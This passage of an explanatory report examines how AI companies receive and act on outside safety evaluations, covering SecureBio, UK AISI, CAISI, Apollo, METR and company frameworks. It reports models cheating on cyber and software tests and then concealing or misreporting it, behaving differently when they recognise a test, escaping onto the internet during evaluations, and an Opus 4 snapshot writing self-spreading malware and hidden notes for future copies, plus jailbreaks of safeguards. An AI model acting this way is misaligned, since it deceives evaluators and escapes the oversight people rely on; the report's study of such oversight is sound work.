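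SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it complies. In its public reports, it states which versions of the model it had, for how long, and whether this access was enough. It describes the tests, tools and settings in enough detail for readers to interpret the scores. It also discloses its funding and other potential conflicts of interest.

The company being tested sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have a result removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio may also withhold hazardous details. When it redacts something, it indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

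These disclosures make it harder for a company to present a rushed test as thorough. Without them, a reader would learn very little from the true statement "SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before release". But disclosure did not give SecureBio its missing day, let alone the other 15. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators have to accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

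### Testing a different version

Evaluators rarely test exactly what the public will use. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The newer checkpoint refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4 had. But the GPT-5.4 figure included refusals by the filters, so SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after release.

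For the next model, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for what SecureBio understood to be a representative launch candidate and for a railfree version of it. SecureBio ran its main test of the full safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The model correctly answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. This result applied to the product people were using, but it came too late to inform the limited release.

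Longer tests can widen the mismatch between the model tested and the model released, because a company may change its model considerably in 20 business days. Evaluators can start the slow tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat the most important ones on the release candidate. SecureBio roughly followed this approach with GPT-6.2 Astra. It delivered preliminary findings after four days, OpenAI changed the model, and SecureBio tested the new version before release.

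### Missing what a model can do

Evaluators can also underestimate a model through poor elicitation, meaning they fail to bring out its full ability. A model may do much better with a different prompt, better tools or more attempts. Refusals also make ability harder to measure. GPT-5.5 refused so many steps in one of SecureBio's protein-design tests that SecureBio found it hard to learn much from the few it completed.

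Counting refusals alone can make a model look safer than it is. On some tasks, GPT-5.5 declined the request and then suggested a "safer" alternative that contained part of the answer. In one task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points.

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere or hide what it can do. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raised the concern that the model might have been reacting to being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

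Behavioural tests still have some use despite this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Mallen also said it was very difficult to know how far results apply outside a test's specific settings. Giving evaluators more time won't solve this on its own, since a model can recognise a long test as well as a short one. Access to the model's chain of thought and internal activity could help more, because evaluators could look there for signs that the model is holding back.

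### Cheating in cyber tests

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of cheating in its capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests. Each task has rules and an intended route to the flag. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get the flag without showing the skill the task is supposed to measure.

The institute tested five models, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, which would be 67 of its 475 runs. If every attempt had produced a flag and nobody had noticed, cheating would have added about 14 percentage points to the model's success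 rate.

The models' own accounts of the cheating were also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that when the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating, so an evaluator who read only the reasoning could miss it.

UK AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in them. It can't rule out a cheat that its reviewers failed to recognise, and it warns that more capable models could find less predictable methods or try harder to conceal them.

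Its American counterpart, CAISI, found successful cheating when it searched its old transcripts. It reported that some models had looked up solutions to cyber exercises on the internet, and that others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness.

A model that cheats by looking up the answer has shown that it will break rules to complete a task, which is a different risk from being able to break into the system. An evaluator should therefore remove that run from the capability score and report the cheating separately.

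### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons not to give evaluators everything they ask for. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and design, and white-box access might allow an attacker to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who has found ways around the safeguards holds information that criminals would like to steal. Evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass one company's trade secrets to another.

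Evaluations can be dangerous to run. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet and into other systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It blamed a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Reuters reported that Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" but halted its own only briefly.

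Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cyber evaluators work with models whose safeguards the company has reduced, and that these tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests such models before release to commit to a set of security practices. OpenAI likewise said it would recommend security controls to outside partners who run higher-risk tests on Astra.

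Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up secure accounts, answer questions and monitor the work, often during the busiest weeks before a launch.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems. An evaluator can fine-tune a model or read its word probabilities through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. For more sensitive work, the evaluator can come to the company's offices. Temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements reduce the risk of leaks, and a dedicated contact can save engineers' time. Other industries already use many of these measures, but some of the newer privacy tools remain too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

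OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access made the government testers more effective at finding weaknesses.

Security is a strong reason to control how evaluators use a model, and sometimes to pause a test until the environment is safe, but it is a weaker reason to limit testing to four days. Giving the same evaluator two more weeks in the same secure environment adds some risk, but mostly it takes staff time and causes delay.

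### When a weakness is a reason to ignore a result

How a weakness in a test affects what the result can support depends on whether it makes the test miss hazards or raise false alarms. Too little time, limited access, poor elicitation and the model's awareness that it is being evaluated mostly cause evaluators to miss hazards, so they are good reasons to doubt a clean result but usually don't justify dismissing an adverse finding.

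Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 4% of release candidates contain a serious hazard and that a company should hold a model if its chance of having one exceeds 8%. A rushed test catches only 40% of hazardous models, but it flags just 2% of safe ones because the evaluator reports only problems it has demonstrated. Of 1,000 models, it flags 16 hazardous ones and about 19 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 45% chance of being hazardous, and the company should hold it. A model that passes still has a 2.5% chance, not much lower than the original 4%. If more time and access let the evaluator catch 80% of hazardous models with the same rate of false alarms, the chance that a passing model is hazardous would fall to about 0.8%. The main benefit of the extra time and access would be a more informative pass.

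Undetected cheating can create a false alarm about what a model can do, and so can a grading mistake or a test that gave the model tools it won't have after release. A company may reasonably set aside a high score on a hacking test, for example, if the transcripts show that the model found the answers online. In each case the company should be able to identify the specific problem and show that the finding disappears without it, not just observe that models sometimes cheat.

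Results from an earlier version can overstate or understate the risks of the released one. If the company has fixed a problem, the old finding may no longer apply, but the company needs to test the fix, preferably with the evaluator who found the problem. When SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra, it could confirm that the fix worked on that benchmark. If OpenAI had only announced a fix, outsiders would have had to take its word for it. A clean result on an old version may also no longer apply, because later training may have introduced a problem.

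An adverse finding is sometimes too preliminary to justify delaying a model's release. For example, an evaluator may have seen something worrying twice in 50 attempts and run out of time to investigate. The company should then give the evaluator more time or the access needed to settle the question. If the evaluator could have settled it in another week and the company refused to wait, the company has a poor case for dismissing the finding as inconclusive.

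## How company rules carry an outside result to the decision

A company's safety framework largely determines who inside the company reads an outside result and whether the company waits for it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both give outside findings a way to reach the people who approve a release. Neither company has promised to answer each finding, and neither lets an outsider block a launch.

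### A capability threshold, then safeguards

Companies typically judge a model in two stages. They first ask whether it has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If it has, they ask whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, describes the ideal version as a pair of measurable limits. If a risk indicator reaches a set level, a safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, and if it can't, the company pauses.

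Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests with score levels set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" that may include third-party evaluation. If the model has reached the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could still happen and how well each protection works. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing or finds the safeguards insufficient. At the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

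An outside result can enter at either stage, but rejecting it has different consequences at each. If an evaluator finds a model more capable than the company's internal tests indicated, and the company relies on its own tests, it never starts the second stage, where it would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. If the evaluator instead reports a jailbreak in a model that the company already accepts is dangerous, the disagreement is only about how much risk remains.

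OpenAI has no fixed rule for resolving such disagreements and relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its stated principles favour the more worrying capability result, because it treats any single capability test as a lower bound, and the higher of two sound lower bounds is the better guide. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and EU rules, OpenAI adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. However, it hasn't committed to applying these principles when it disagrees with an outside evaluator.

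### OpenAI's route

OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators on a model's capabilities only if it "deem[s]" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The promise on safeguard testing has similar conditions. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions on the evidence. Under the companion framework, which is looser still, OpenAI "may solicit" outside input.

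OpenAI gives its internal Capabilities Report as an example of what might prompt deeper testing. This is one weakness, because if the internal tests underestimate a model, OpenAI will have less reason to bring in the outside evaluators who could correct the mistake. In the earlier worked example, a test that caught 80% of the 40 hazardous models still passed 8. If that were the internal test, and outsiders saw only the models it flagged, they would never see those 8.

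OpenAI does more than this rule requires. It says in its account of its external testing that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. But the company could test less next year without breaking any commitment.

An outside expert's opinion "will form part of the analysis" that the advisory group receives. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because the framework gives the evaluator no right to present a finding to the leadership directly, the finding may reach them only as a line in someone else's summary.

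OpenAI's public explanation of a deployment decision may not mention an outside finding. The company has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its reasoning for the decision and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". A finding that OpenAI considered and set aside was arguably not decisive. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

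OpenAI reviews and approves publications by its outside assessors, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract terms it has published, an assessor needs written approval before disclosing results from a model that isn't yet public. This keeps trade secrets and hazardous details confidential, but an assessor who disagrees with a release can't warn the public beforehand without OpenAI's consent.

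OpenAI's strongest commitment on adverse findings is that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it "will validate" the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A demonstrated universal jailbreak would surely count as such evidence, whoever found it. However, the commitment has no deadline, and OpenAI doesn't have to hold the release during the review.

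### Anthropic's route

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 centres on Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic's internal experts draft the Risk Report, which includes evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate". The company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for feedback on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the report with "any available external feedback". These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it.

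They then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of the directors. The policy requires them to pass on their decision, the report and the internal feedback, but not external feedback, so an outsider's objection could reach the chief executive without reaching the board or the trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

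Anthropic also has a more formal process called external review. A reviewer receives the Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publishes an assessment of its reasoning, including any disagreements and recommendations. Anthropic doesn't restrict what the reviewer can publish, including criticism of the company, except to protect confidential information. OpenAI's published contract terms give its assessors considerably less freedom.

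But Anthropic has to commission this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Crossing the threshold roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that AI has doubled the pace of progress. A model's ability to help novices make biological weapons doesn't trigger a review by itself. The trust can request a review in other cases.

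The review also comes late. After the two executives approve the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust, and sends it to reviewers within a week of that, asking for comments within 30 days. If the executives approved a report and the board received it on 1 October, the reviewer might get it on 8 October and publish on 7 November. Many of the models in the report would have been on sale since before 1 October. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, an external review is more likely to influence the next release than the one it examines, and Anthropic has no duty to reply to it.

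| Rule | When outsiders take part | Who decides | What the company must do with the result | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | If OpenAI "deem[s]" it warranted and it is "available and feasible" | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Put expert opinions before the advisory group; review safeguards if there is reasonable evidence of failure | Duty to consider |
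| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | OpenAI "may solicit" input | Refers to the *Preparedness Framework* | "Take into account" evidence such as outside evaluations when judging thresholds | Duty to consider |
| Anthropic, outside tests and feedback | "As appropriate" for tests; "usually" for feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Send available feedback to both before they decide | Duty to consider |
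| Anthropic, external review | A heavily redacted report on a model past the AI research threshold, or at the trust's request | The same two executives, usually before the review is finished | Ask the reviewer to publish its findings | Disclosure-only |

### What "inform" leaves open

Both companies use firmer language about safeguards than about outside evidence, for which the verbs are "inform", "take into account" and "form part of". Models that cross OpenAI's High threshold are "required to have robust and effective safeguards" before deployment. In the companion framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. These are release conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

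Like any duty to consider a finding, this commitment allows almost any decision. A company would break it only if the finding never reached the executives, and an outsider would need internal records to discover that.

Anthropic partly addresses this by commissioning a third party, about once a year, to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The auditor could discover that outside feedback never reached the chief executive. But Anthropic limits the audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the auditor wouldn't have to ask whether the executives had a good reason for rejecting the feedback.

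### The industry's view of outside assessment

The loose wording fits the industry's stated view of the purpose of outside assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three purposes. Outsiders can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests or checking its methods. They can examine whether its conclusions hold up under different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or over one may also need assessment by independent methods.

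Rerunning tests could help settle the disagreements that the frameworks leave to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication often reveals mistakes in the original test, or scores that shift unexpectedly with small changes to the prompt. Replication is most useful for results that are surprising or close to a threshold, which are also the results a company and an evaluator are most likely to disagree about.

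The type of assessment closest to the release decision is what the Forum calls a holistic review. The reviewer follows the company's argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This requires several exchanges with the developer, which are hard to fit into the week or two that evaluators often get.

The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. It points out that few organisations can do this work well and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. These are fair reasons not to give every evaluator a veto, but they do much less to justify not answering evaluators. A company that thinks a test was badly designed can usually explain why in a paragraph, and the lack of agreed standards makes that explanation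 more useful.

### How 12 companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks that companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each framework on every criterion, quoting the framework and explaining their reasons.

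Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors' commitments.

The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best commitments scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance matters most for outside results because it covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company lets others audit. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies can close this gap without better evaluation science, because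 other industries have long known how to separate the people who check a risk from those who profit by accepting it.

The researchers assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, so a low score doesn't show that a company ignores outside findings. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. The benchmark was demanding for such a young industry, and Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced.

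### Rules the company can rewrite

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The biggest change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now presents its most ambitious standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, and it remains free to pause in others.

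Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Critics see the loss of these unilateral commitments as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints about the company.

Under the old policy, if Anthropic accepted an outside evaluator's finding that its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capability level, it was committed to pausing. Under version 3.0, it can accept the same finding and go ahead, as long as it explains why the benefits justify the risk. But version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and external review of them, so outsiders can see and criticise much more of the reasoning.

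On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, which reduced management's discretion. On 8 July, it clarified that it will not treat the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. Because that threshold is one of the conditions for a compulsory review, the clarification also limits when Anthropic has to commission one.

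OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A test result that was previously unacceptable could therefore become acceptable because of a competitor's release.

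OpenAI also fell behind its own timetable for updating the framework. In April 2025, it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 19 August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. The post described stronger safeguards for Astra but still linked to the April 2025 framework. An outside evaluator can't easily show that a model fails a standard while the company is still writing that standard.

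Evaluators may also learn late of changes to a company's rules. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material change to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish what changed and why. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

### Changes since September 2026

OpenAI offered outside assessors a larger role on 22 September 2026, when it published four areas and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment. The first two explicitly include external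 deployment, so an assessor could examine the argument for a release as well as the model.

The first agreements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

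In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Such access matters for release decisions because talking to employees and reading internal messages could show whether an earlier finding reached the people in charge and how seriously they took it.

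Two days after the agreements, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, that group is responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment. The post doesn't amend the framework, and "may" could be careless drafting. If the word is accurate, some releases could go ahead without review by the group that is supposed to weigh outside evidence.

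## What companies have done with outside findings

A company with loose rules could still respond well to outside findings. The most systematic evidence on whether companies do is a study that the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published on 18 November 2026. For the study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for signs that companies and governments had acted on evaluators' findings.

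### How the Belfer researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, about two and a half each.

Most of those findings gave companies nothing specific to fix. The researchers kept only adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. They judged this by the companies' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that the standard came from outside. That left 211 findings, or 19% of the total. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

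They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed it. Only 25 findings had such a response, leaving 154 (86.0%) without one.

The researchers also found little evidence that governments acted on the findings. They documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

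Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than that companies ignore 86% of warnings. No company appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December 2026.

### What moves the 86%

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's filter misses a class of dangerous requests. A week later, the company retrains the filter and mentions "improved safety filters" in its release notes. The hazard is gone, but because the company didn't attribute the change to the finding, the finding still counts as having no response, just as it would if the company had ignored the report.

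Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems they have fixed without announcing it. If companies quietly fixed a third of the 154 problems, the share with no fix at all would be about 57%. For that share to fall below half, they would need to have quietly fixed at least 65. That's possible, but companies like to publicise their safety work, so they would probably have reported some of those fixes. But announcing a fix means admitting that a safeguard failed, and the details can help attackers. The second concern is easier to deal with, since a company can say that it has fixed a problem without saying how.

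The definition also leaves out explanations. If a company shows that a test was badly designed and changes nothing, it has answered the evaluator but has not mitigated anything. A reasoned reply like this would satisfy a duty to respond, so the 86% may overstate how often companies would have broken such a duty. "Proportionate" is also a judgement, and a more lenient researcher might have accepted some narrow patches that this team rejected.

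The choice of denominator matters less. If the researchers had used all 211 adverse findings, the share without a response would have been between 73% and 88%, depending on how many of the 32 findings that did not meet the significant-risk criteria received one.

The count favours the companies in some ways. A response can qualify even if the evaluator never checked that it worked, or if the company would have made the same change anyway. Outside findings may therefore have made a model safer in fewer than the 25 cases counted.

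For release decisions, the main difficulty is timing, because a finding can't affect a launch that has already happened. Academics often test models already on the market, and by the time they publish, the company may have replaced the model or may never have heard of the finding. A single percentage that combines findings from before and after release can't show how often unfavorable findings change a launch.

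The researchers could also count only published findings. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind didn't name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but didn't name the testers. A finding that reaches a company this way may never appear in public, whether the company fixed the problem or ignored it. OpenAI and its evaluators agree on excerpts of the evaluators' reports for its system cards, but OpenAI has the final say on what goes in.

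Evaluators may hesitate to complain when a company doesn't act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues describe them as dependent on company goodwill, and an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms. Outside evaluations are also a minority of those cited in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 cards and found that 68% were internal.

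In the cases below, outside findings led to several product changes, but no company has said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a launch because of an outside evaluator's result.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic reported the results in the model's system card, quoting Apollo at length. According to those results, the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In staged scenarios, it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

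Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But because the rate of deception was so high, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic responded that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and that they believed it happened mainly because the snapshot readily obeyed harmful instructions in a system prompt. While investigating, they discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They didn't think this explained everything, and they made several changes to how they trained the model.

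Anthropic also criticised the test. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a prompt asking for an ordinary helpful assistant. Some details were visibly artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." These are good reasons to question how often the behaviour would occur in normal use, but they don't explain why the snapshot behaved so much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called that increase highly concerning.

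Anthropic then released a later version. The company acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, based on similar scenarios it had run itself.

Apollo's advice concerned the snapshot, and the product changed considerably before launch, so Anthropic did not release the model Apollo had warned about. But Anthropic already knew about the problem and would probably have made many of the same changes without Apollo. It decided to launch based on its own view that the changes had worked. Repeating Apollo's tests on the final model would have shown whether the advice still applied, and would presumably have taken much less time than the original work because the tests already existed.

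This case also shows how hard the Belfer researchers' task was. The system card names the evaluator, reports the adverse finding and describes specific changes, but it also says Anthropic had already largely found the problem. Careful readers could disagree about whether that counts as a response with explicit attribution.

Apollo's advice also covered internal use, but outside tests can come too late to inform decisions about it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

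### What government testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. The two accounts are among the clearest public examples of companies acting on outside findings.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user. CAISI had early access to the system and attacked it again after release. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to get past the product's protections about half the time. The agency reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

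From May 2025, UK AISI tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, which launched in July, and GPT-5, which launched in August. The two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI bypassed safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain parts of its classifiers.

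According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings while developing an attack, which would probably get the account banned. UK AISI had tested with account bans switched off and with inside information, so some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder for a real attacker to discover.

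This is better evidence than a company's statement that it fixed something, because the evaluator tested the fixes. But the account groups the fixes by type, so a reader can't match each report to what OpenAI did about it. It also doesn't indicate that either launch depended on the results. OpenAI describes the work as a continuing collaboration that it deliberately didn't tie to an individual launch.

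Anthropic reported that the two institutes had found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after deployment. It patched some of them, and in response to one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. For the most recent jailbreak it described, Anthropic said only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

The companies chose these examples, so they probably show the process at its best. But UK AISI welcomed both accounts, and its own later results are consistent with progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The comparison between the two models can't show how much of the improvement came from outside findings, since the companies were working on their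 safeguards anyway.

The findings in these accounts were also relatively easy to act on. Engineers can reproduce a working attack that an evaluator hands over, and a repair that takes a day causes the company little disruption. Apollo's advice was more demanding, because following it would have meant giving up the launch date if the problem had still been there when Anthropic was ready to launch.

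### GPT-5.5: a fix that the evaluator couldn't confirm

OpenAI faced a harder choice in April 2026 over the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

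OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration issue then prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April and released the model.

In OpenAI's defence, it had changed the product in response to the finding, and its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the fix for the severe cases. UK AISI also cautioned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and some other protections that real networks have, so success there may exaggerate what the model could do in a real attack.

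But the caution about simulated networks concerns the model's capability, whereas the jailbreak was a finding about its safeguards. UK AISI, which had found the jailbreak, couldn't establish whether the new version of the safeguards would hold. If a faulty configuration was the only obstacle, a short delay might have been enough to find out. OpenAI's account of its own tests gave outsiders some reason for confidence, but much less than a retest by UK AISI in which the safeguards held.

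OpenAI handled SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra more convincingly in November, because SecureBio could confirm the fix before release. The retest covered only one benchmark, but neither the GPT-5.5 nor the Claude Opus 4 case included one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a result with no usable number

A company can't always tell how it should act on an outside result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

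The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model cheated more than any other publicly tested model. It took advantage of flaws in the test software, got hold of answers it wasn't supposed to see and then tried to hide what it had done. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
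|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

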